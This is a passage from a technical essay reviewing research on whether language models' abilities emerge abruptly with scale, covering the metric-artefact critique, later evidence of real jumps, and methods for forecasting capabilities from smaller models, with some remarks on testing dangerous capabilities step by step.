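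Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in another way. Suppose a question has two options and successive models give the right one a probability of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. The usual score depends only on which option the model rates highest, so it goes 0, 0, 1, 1. The Brier score, where lower is better, is here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, so it goes 0.36, 0.27, 0.23, 0.16. A real test has many questions that models start getting right at different points, which makes the jump more gradual, but it can still be steep if most of the questions are about equally hard.

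### Three tests: arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to the public at the time in four versions, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had each version multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples, and scored the same answers in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest model when they scored answers of four or five digits by exact match. It improved steadily from one size to the next when they used token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

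They also generated more test questions. With these, all four versions beat chance even when scored by exact match, and scores fell as answers got longer, at roughly the rate p^n implies. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because only the scoring and the number of questions changed. But the line runs through only four points. The exact-match score rose sharply across the largest gap between them, a factor of 26 in parameters, and they tested no model within that gap.

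For models that the public couldn't use, the team turned to published results. If jumps come from scoring, they should cluster under certain metrics, whatever the task. The team used an emergence score that the creators of BIG-Bench had devised:

score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes)

The measure is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any emergence by this measure. In the list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, 4 of the 39 metrics did, and two of them, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. The researchers then checked LaMDA's Brier scores on tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared.

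The survey is less decisive than the 92 per cent figure suggests. The figure's significance depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, and some of the other 37, such as "gender minority bias score", appear to suit only a handful of tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, so jumps could have shown up under other metrics. The emergence score can also miss large jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 a jump, but the range is 85 and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the threshold that Schaeffer's team used.

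The paper also raises the possibility that some apparent emergent abilities may be luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper says about a million), and a few will look dramatic by chance.

In the last test, the team reversed the procedure and tried to create sudden leaps in networks that process images, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of photographs it reconstructed with an error below a fixed cut-off. With suitable cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.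 These experiments show that the choice of score can create an apparent jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

Schaeffer and his colleagues wrote in the paper that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some earlier reports of them appeared to be mirages. The experiments don't support the stronger claims made in public. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", and the institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable models.

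### What the other side had already seen

Wei and colleagues had noticed the effect of scoring a year earlier. In an appendix, they plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where its score had jumped. Up to about 10^22 FLOP, the scores were flat but the loss was falling. So both camps agreed that small models can improve at a task while their scores stay at zero, but they disagreed about how much this explains. Wei's team reported that the loss did not straightforwardly indicate when the score would begin to rise. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent where the score began to rise sharply.

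The three multiple-choice tasks in that appendix raise a less obvious problem for the critics, which is that a smooth improvement is not always an early stage of the ability, and some of it may only reflect a model becoming less overconfident. As the models grew, the loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right ones, which Wei's team attribute to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only at a certain size, and that was when scores rose. For example, a model that knows nothing about two two-option questions might give the right answer a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other, for an average loss of 2.31. A second model that knows equally little but gives 0.50 both times has an average loss of 0.69. The second model's loss is more than two-thirds lower even though it knows no more about the questions, and its average Brier score is also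 better, at 0.25 compared with 0.49.

Their other, weaker reply was to rescore three of the writing tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words of an answer with those of a reference text. The jumps remained, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that these metrics can also produce abrupt jumps. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triplets and runs of four, so the score is zero if any share is zero. A correct three-word answer therefore scores zero because it contains no run of four. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) later provided better evidence, reporting abrupt changes that remain under continuous metrics.

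Another defence accepts the mathematics but denies that it matters much. Wei wrote that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a near miss. Anderljung and colleagues took the same position in an appendix to their white paper, pointing out that what matters for a self-driving car is how often it crashes. Many dangerous abilities also seem to require complete success, just as a burglar gets nothing if he can't open the last locked door.

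Scoring a task as "all or nothing" can hide a lot of danger when success rates are very low. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If failed attempts are quick and harmless to the attacker and a success is easy to recognise, as is often the case when cracking software on one's own computer, an attacker can run the model 1,000 times and have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same model is nearly useless to someone mixing dangerous chemicals, because each attempt is slow and a mistake may be fatal. Before treating a tiny success rate as safe, testers need to know how many attempts an attacker can make.

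Anderljung and colleagues also objected that nobody knows in advance which smooth metric to use, and I think this objection is the more damaging one for forecasting. Suppose three models are asked for 12 × 15, which is 180. One answers 179, another answers 190, and the third adds instead of multiplying and answers 27. The closest number is 179, but 190 has only one wrong digit, and the model that answered 27 may have made only one mistake in its method, choosing the wrong operation. Each way of giving partial credit ranks the models differently and could lead to a different forecast. Schaeffer's team could pick token edit distance because they already had the results for the largest model.

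*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends on what a score means for actual mastery of the task, as well as on the metric's mathematical form. It also reports a separate deflationary explanation from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed leaps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and a growing ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This would help a forecaster only if those components improved predictably and someone knew what combination of them each task required.

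### Complexity researchers on the word "emergence"

Both sides had been arguing about the shape of curves. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) doubt that any such curve could settle the matter. In the study of complex systems, they write, emergence means at least that a system has organised itself so that a much shorter description can predict its behaviour. This does not have to happen suddenly. Engineers, for example, can predict how water will flow through a pipe from a few bulk quantities such as pressure, without following individual molecules.

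By this standard, a leap on a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. To verify a claim of emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and show that it had formed new, compact representations that it uses to perform the task. Most of the literature on language models reports only scores. The review concludes that little of what people call emergent in these models has much to do with the technical sense of the word, and that "learning" or "compression" would usually be an adequate description. It cites a more persuasive case, unpublished at the time, in which Guth and Ménard found that the statistical structure of an image network's weights changed in kind at a particular point. The review expresses more scepticism about emergent intelligence than about emergent capabilities, and describes emergent intelligence in language models as unproven.

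The idea of emergence, borrowed from physics, fits language models imperfectly, because training adjusts each of a model's parameters individually, using a vast amount of human text. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so order appears in large numbers of them without any such adjustment. If a model can suddenly add, the ability comes partly from the many sums people wrote in the training text.

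Krakauer and colleagues have a good case for more precise language, but the 2023 argument does not depend on their standard. A model that learned to write computer viruses by memorising thousands of unrelated tricks would not show emergence in their sense, but its developer might still have failed to predict the ability.

### Does "smooth" mean "predictable"?

A smooth curve isn't necessarily predictable, though Schaeffer and colleagues describe their rescored curves as both. A curve can be smooth in the mathematical sense and still run flat for a long way before bending upwards, and someone who has seen only the flat part can't tell where the bend will come. In their tests on language models, Schaeffer and colleagues redrew curves whose endings they already knew. A test of prediction would withhold the largest model's score, forecast it from the smaller models' scores, and then compare the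 two. Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could forecast exact-match scores from smooth metrics, and called it an open question. Researchers have since built forecasting methods on such surrogate metrics.

A good forecast of a smooth metric, such as per-token accuracy, can still give a poor forecast of success on the whole task. Suppose a developer expects the next model to get each token right with a probability of 0.90, give or take 0.05. Its exact-match score on a ten-token answer could then be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Success on longer tasks is even more sensitive to small differences in reliability. In a task with a hundred steps, a reliability of 0.95 per step gives a success rate of 0.6 per cent, while 0.99 gives 37 per cent. Few people would be confident of forecasting reliability that precisely for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

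The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false. Two models can both get 90 per cent of tokens right but differ widely in how many ten-token answers they get fully right. A model whose errors are independent gets about 35 per cent of the answers right. A model that gets every token right in nine answers out of ten, and every token wrong in the tenth, gets 90 per cent right. A forecaster who has only the average token accuracy can't tell which of these models to expect.

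Developers can still predict a sharp rise in a score if they understand its cause. If they knew how p was rising and that errors were independent, they could calculate the steep part of the exact-match curve before training the model. The critique is valuable here because it shows that, for some abilities, tests with enough questions and partial credit could detect progress in small models that seemed to show none.

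The critique changes the first premise but does not remove it. In these cases, smaller models did give a means of predicting the ability, but nobody was using it. This made little difference to a developer who was about to train a larger model in 2023, because nobody could say which smooth metric to watch for an ability that no model had yet shown. It matters more over a longer period, because researchers can look for a way to find the right metric. The critique also covers only the abilities examined in the paper. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

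Although this was not its aim, the critique also supports testing models on each step of a dangerous task. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes ten steps. Testers who record only complete break-ins will see the success rates in the middle column of the table above, which go from 0.1 per cent to 1.3 and then 11 before reaching a dangerous level. Testers who let the model attempt each step separately, and correct its mistakes before moving on, will see it complete an average of 5 steps out of 10, then 6.5, then 8. They will notice its progress well before it can carry out the whole attack alone. But they have to divide the attack into the steps that a model would really take. If the model finds a shorter way in, it needs fewer steps, and its success rate will rise faster than their scores suggest.

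## Evidence that some jumps are real

Since Schaeffer and colleagues published their work, other researchers have reported abilities that arrive abruptly even on continuous scores, which should smooth out any jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that such scoring explained every jump. Most of the later studies used small models and simple tasks, because examining a jump closely requires training the same model many times or testing many of its checkpoints.

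### Abilities plotted against loss

Wei and colleagues had plotted scores mainly against model size or training computation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, plots them against loss instead. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less, so loss may be a better guide to how much a model has learned.

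The team trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints during training on 12 tasks. For each task, the results of all three models fell on roughly the same curve, so anyone who knew a checkpoint's loss could predict its score little better by also knowing the model's size. On eight tasks the score rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K, and GSM8K translated into Chinese.

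To see whether scoring had created the flat stretch, the researchers rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score did not, but it can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident. In its full form, it adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A model that gives 0.25 to each of four options scores

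0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

on every question without knowing anything. A Brier score on a four-option test is therefore evidence of knowledge only once it drops below 0.75. In the experiment it fell before the threshold too, but it did not beat that baseline until loss reached the threshold.

The paper applies the same reasoning to Schaeffer's result that jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under the Brier score. If Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options, only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks they plotted, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models was not evidence of the ability. The division is a guess about their calculation, but a plausible one, because the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise have been surprisingly good.

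The evidence for the threshold is limited because it comes mainly from three training runs. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, but none of them clearly did better than guessing on the four tasks. The researchers did not rescore the arithmetic tasks with a continuous measure. On the exams, they found a bend followed by gradual improvement, not a leap to mastery.

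Loss itself is predictable, so a developer who knew the threshold for a task could estimate which future model would cross it. But the developer learns the threshold only after a model has crossed it, and the 2.2 threshold doesn't apply to models that use different text or split it into tokens differently.

### Ten runs, two outcomes

Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the text in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Large models are so expensive to train that a scaling curve usually shows a single run at each size, so it is unclear how much of the curve's shape is due to chance.

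For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard trained small models with 200 different seeds at each size. Models of the same size otherwise had the same design and training data. They practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on adding 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models able to do it and others mostly failing.

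Exact match might have exaggerated the split, so the team also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. The two groups remained under this score, which is a continuous counterpart of exact match because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose a laboratory trains ten models at each of five sizes, and models of the same size differ only in their random seed. A model that learns the right method scores 85 per cent, and one that doesn't scores 5 per cent.

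| Parameters | Models that learn the method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 of 10 | 5% |
| 2 billion | 2 of 10 | 21% |
| 4 billion | 5 of 10 | 45% |
| 8 billion | 8 of 10 | 69% |
| 16 billion | 10 of 10 | 85% |

The average score rises fairly evenly, but no model in the table scores 21, 45 or 69. A company that trained one model at each size would see only scores of 5 and 85. If the shares in the table are the true odds, there is a 40 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.5) that its three smallest models all lack the ability. The next model would then have an 80 per cent chance of having it. There is also a 10 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.5) that the company would see the ability at 2 billion parameters but not at 4 billion. A finer score would not remove these jumps, because the models themselves differ in whether they have the ability.

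The average could also mislead a company that did train all ten models. If its danger threshold were 50 per cent, an average of 21 per cent would look safe, although two of the ten would be far above it.

The real addition results followed this pattern fairly closely. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose more gradually. But by every measure the team used, successful runs appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the experiments that varied width. (Layers are the successive stages of a network, and attention heads are components that draw information from earlier tokens.) The task therefore did have a minimum model size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so someone with only one run per size could easily overestimate it.

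Chance can also produce the U-shaped curves that Shevlane and colleagues worried about. In a second task, counting, the average score fell as the models got wider and then rose again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful models kept improving with width.

The split is less clear-cut in models closer to those people use. The researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, reset the last layers to random values and trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The loss on the MMLU answers also split, while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. This result is in tension with the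 claim that loss determines ability.

However, these groups differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in multiple-choice form at all, which is hardly a new intellectual ability. Resetting the last layers of a finished model is also a poor substitute for training it from scratch. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format every time with the same mixture.

The average score can also jump. In another experiment, the team trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", English requires moving "does" to the front, but a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Most six-layer models learned the English rule and scored 100 per cent, while some learned the cruder one and scored zero. When the researchers varied the training sentences instead of model size, the average rose sharply from near zero to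 about 80 per cent.

### Watching one ability arrive

Comparing finished models doesn't show when during training each one gained the ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a set of open models with published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. The tasks were simple, such as copying a string of digits, continuing a numbered list, and predicting which name comes next in a sentence about Mary and John.

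The measure was the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. The p^n argument can't explain a jump in this measure, because it involves only one token. In the plotted runs, the probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Later checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, so a jump could take less than 1 per cent of the run. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned to copy. Larger models learned earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs succeeded.

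The study also offers a cause. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much the token influences the next prediction. To copy a string, some heads have to put most of their weight on one particular token. The relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly before the jump and concentrated it on the right tokens afterward. For 16 heads, the researchers replaced the attention weights in the checkpoint before the jump with those from the checkpoint after it, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier model could already do most of the other computation that copying requires.

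Artificial tasks suggested why such patterns take so long to find. In one, models had to apply a simple rule that depended only on neighbouring cells in a row. They learned it easily on short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the right cells, the models learned the rule almost at once. Longer rows left the rule unchanged and only made the relevant cells harder to find.

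This result is limited because these were single test questions. Baherwani and colleagues found that different examples of the same copying task could jump at different steps. A benchmark of several hundred examples would average those jumps into a gradual rise. They also cite an earlier proposal that the smooth fall in overall loss is the sum of many small skills, each learned abruptly. If that is right, a broad ability made up of many such skills could grow fairly steadily, even though the model learned each one suddenly.

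### Progress that the score does not show

The result with imposed attention weights suggests that a model can have much of an ability before any of it shows. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden progress directly in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained small models on ten tasks with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. As they increased the computation, six of the ten tasks showed two clear phases, with loss on the answers barely moving or falling slowly before it dropped steeply.

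Adding two binary numbers requires tracking the carried digit. Naidu and colleagues fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to read the carry from a model's internal values, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe fitted to an untrained network. They could read the carry for the early digits while the model's loss was still flat. They call such internal signals "quiet features", and suggest that loss stayed flat because a model that has learned only part of a method still gets the answer wrong.

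A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the team also removed the signals and measured the effect. Erasing the carry from a model that added 16-digit binary numbers almost perfectly raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, whereas erasing a random signal made practically no difference. Erasing another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, did nothing at 16 digits but wrecked performance at 32. These results show that models which had already mastered addition relied on the carry, but not that its early appearance caused the drop in loss. Many of the quiet features also faded after the drop, and the researchers did not establish why.

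This complicates the advice to replace crude scores with continuous ones. The loss on the answers was already continuous, and it still missed the progress. Only by looking inside the network could the researchers see it, and they knew what to look for because they knew the algorithm. (Whether such precursors can forecast an ability in advance is a separate matter.)

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) makes a similar claim about ordinary text. Hong and Hong trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, several statistics of its output changed together, and the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The loss curve showed no break there. They present this as an answer to Schaeffer's critique,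 but they counted a word as correct only if every letter was right, which is the kind of all-or-nothing rule he warned about. They also tested only one tiny model on one small body of text, so the study adds little to the case for real jumps.

### Abilities that vanish and return

Baherwani and colleagues assumed that once a model started to answer correctly, it would keep doing so. Their checks on Pythia supported this assumption, but it does not always hold. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo3, an open model family, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model is about 80 times the size of the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

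In one test, a prompt gives three solved addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, and one that continues the pattern answers 4. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81 per cent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training. The swings remained when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers instead of counting correct ones.

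Wen and colleagues ruled out some ordinary explanations for the swings. One further training step hardly changed the results, so the swings were not just step-to-step noise. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The researchers think that simple habits and more general methods compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which the model uses. Bigger models were steadier on the easier tests but swung in the same way on harder ones.

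The tests deliberately include a tempting wrong answer, so a score of zero may mean only that the model gave that answer. It does not show that the model forgot how to subtract for 20 billion tokens. Testers still face much the same practical problem, because a checkpoint can look incapable when the checkpoints just before and after it do not.

The differences also survived further training. The team picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on these tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done consistently badly, and gave both the same extra training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8. The earlier one also beat the final checkpoint of pre-training. So tests of a mid-run checkpoint, which usually underestimate what the finished model can do, may sometimes overestimate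 it.

### How much of the first premise comes back

In these experiments, some abilities stay near zero even on continuous scores and then appear quickly, at a point that varies from run to run. This is evidence against the hope, left open by Schaeffer's critique, that better scoring would always show an ability developing. It supports the first premise, that an ability can appear that smaller models gave no way to predict.

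But an ability can appear abruptly in one run and still follow a predictable trend across many. In the invented example, a laboratory that trained ten small models at each size could watch the number of successes out of ten rise from 0 to 2 to 5 and make a decent guess about the next size. The smaller models would help it predict the odds that a larger model has the ability. The premise still holds in a narrower form, since a developer may be unable to tell from earlier runs whether its own next model will have the ability.

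None of these studies involved a dangerous capability, and a jump in the ability to copy digits is weak evidence that the ability to design a weapon would jump too. Larger models also tended to succeed more reliably, so chance may hardly matter for abilities well within a frontier model's reach. It would matter most for abilities that have only just become learnable at that size, which are the new abilities that worried the 2023 authors. Nobody is likely to settle this by experiment at full scale, since a company that spends $100 million or more on a training run won't repeat it nine times with different seeds.

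If chance plays a part at that scale, tests on the model in training become more valuable than forecasts from other models, because only the tests show how that run has turned out. One test may not be enough, given how much neighbouring checkpoints of OLMo3 differed. Finding no dangerous capabilities in one model would also be weaker evidence about a second model trained with the same recipe, so the second would need its own tests.

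## Whether a capability can be forecast before it appears

Developers can forecast an ability fairly easily once their models have begun to show it, because they can extend the curve of the models' scores. If every score so far is zero, they have no curve to extend. The first premise of the 2023 argument is about abilities still at zero, but the longest-range successful forecasts have been for abilities that small models already had. Since then, researchers have devoted much of their work to finding another measurement that changes while the score stays flat.

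### GPT-4's coding scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used much smaller models to forecast two of GPT-4's results. To predict its loss, OpenAI fitted a scaling law that levels off at a minimum loss, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and the prediction proved accurate.

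The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer marks by running the answers. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, followed a power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is the training computation and α and k are positive constants. As an invented example, let the left-hand side halve with each hundredfold increase in computation, from 4 to 2 to 1. For a single problem, those values correspond to pass rates of 1.8, 13.5 and 37 per cent. The next halving, to 0.5, gives a forecast of 61 per cent. The pass rates rise unevenly, but the quantity on the left falls in a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

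This time the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the result for one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

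A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but the method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it leaves out any ability the small models lack. The average logarithm of the pass rate also isn't the score most people care about. A model that passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent has the same average logarithm as a model that passes both 30 per cent of the time, though the first succeeds on half its attempts overall.

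OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a past bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training method, so outsiders could not repeat its forecasts.

### A hundred thousand attempts

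*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an open attempt at the same thing. Its method, PassUntil, lets a model try a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, then divides the successes by the attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated pass rate is 0.005 per cent, which an ordinary test would record as zero. The team capped the attempts at about 100,000 per problem.

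To extend such tiny rates to larger models, they used much the same formula as the 2023 critique of emergent abilities:

pass rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. On suitable logarithmic axes this is a straight line too. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, ranging from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and forecast the largest in each series from the others. They fitted a separate curve to each problem, with some help from the loss on the correct answers.

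| Test | Forecast pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract highlights the 0.05 per cent error, which is the best of the four results and probably partly luck. A simpler fit to each test's average missed by between 9 and 21 per cent, though it did better than the more elaborate fit on Emoji Movie, where a model names a film from a row of emoji. The range is also short, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next and took about 2.6 times as much computation, because the team increased the training text in proportion.

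On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unnatural pattern from its prompt, performance improved faster than the formula predicted, and the improvement sped up as models grew. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". The other three tasks gave too few data points to judge, because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. A developer who extended a straight line through the early results on an accelerating task would underestimate the larger model's ability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

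The team showed mathematically that the acceleration would not be explained by tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits overall performance, so progress slows. They suspect instead that a network contains more than one method of solving a task, and that a method which is useless in small models may improve faster than the others and take over. But they only fitted curves to results they already had, and did not show that anyone could forecast this change.

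PassUntil suits tasks with a quick automatic check, such as running a program. It is impractical for laboratory procedures, which nobody can try 100,000 times. It also fails on multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses hide the tiny success rates it is meant to detect.

### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further reason that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Its nine authors include all three critics who had suggested a year earlier that emergent abilities might be a mirage.

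To mark a multiple-choice question, the tester takes only the model's probabilities for the listed options, rescales them to sum to 1, and checks whether the correct option has the highest. The score therefore also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 scores a point if three wrong options get 0.2 each, but nothing if one wrong option gets the whole 0.6.

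The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as training computation increases, so a model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. For example, the probability of the right option might rise from 0.01 to 0.05 while that of the most likely wrong option rises from 0.005 to 0.08. The loss on the correct answer would fall considerably, but the model would now choose the wrong option instead of the right one.

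The team measured the loss of predictability across five families of models and a dozen benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a family's scores tracked its training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. The share fell to about 40 per cent when they rescaled the probabilities among the listed options, and it was lower still when they scored accuracy. Using the Brier score, which had made jumps disappear in the 2023 critique, did not restore predictability.

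Averaging over a long exam doesn't remove the problem either. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the score unless one of them overtakes the right answer, so shifts in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they left open whether this can be done. They found that for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. A developer who wants a test of dangerous knowledge with predictable results would probably do better with open-ended questions.

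### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with the harder situation, where every available model is still guessing. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the score start to rise at an earlier stage of pre-training, and that more examples bring the rise further forward. This gives a forecaster something to measure. In effect, the method has five steps:

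1. Take a series of checkpoints from a small model, all of them near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, find the pre-training loss at which the score begins to rise.
4. Fit a curve to show how that loss changes with the amount of data.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

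The curve is

E = k(log D)^a + C

where E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are fitted constants. The answer at the end of step five is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without any fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four of their tests, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld the later checkpoints of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. The method could forecast the rise on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show it. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

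An error of 0.1 in loss can represent a lot of computation, because loss falls so slowly. The team's attempt at a harder forecast, on a benchmark of programming problems called APPS, shows this. The largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of the problems. The method predicted that real progress would start at a loss 0.15 lower, which the researchers estimated would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to check the forecast against.

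A fourfold range is less than the tenfold increase in computation that might separate one generation of models from the next, but it could still be useful within a single training run. A checkpoint a quarter of the way through has used a quarter of the computation, so a method with a fourfold range could predict from there an ability that would appear before the end. For a task like CommonsenseQA, the prediction would be possible only after the halfway mark. Nobody has shown that this works on a dangerous ability in a frontier model, and the developer would have to fine-tune many copies of several checkpoints to find out.

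Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change that training would have brought about anyway, or expose an ability the model already has. They also warn that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that require a model to combine many skills, such as attacking a computer network. The method also requires training examples, which for a weapons task means collecting hundreds of worked solutions and training models to be better at the task.

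### Borrowing other people's models

Training a family of models is expensive, which is one reason the curves of 2022 had so few points. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

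Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. One weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three such averages for about 97 per cent. Within each model family, the main average rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, though families differed in how much computation they needed to reach a given level. The researchers could therefore put all the models on one scale, fit an S-shaped curve relating that scale to weak models' performance on a harder task, and extend the curve to predict how strong models would perform.

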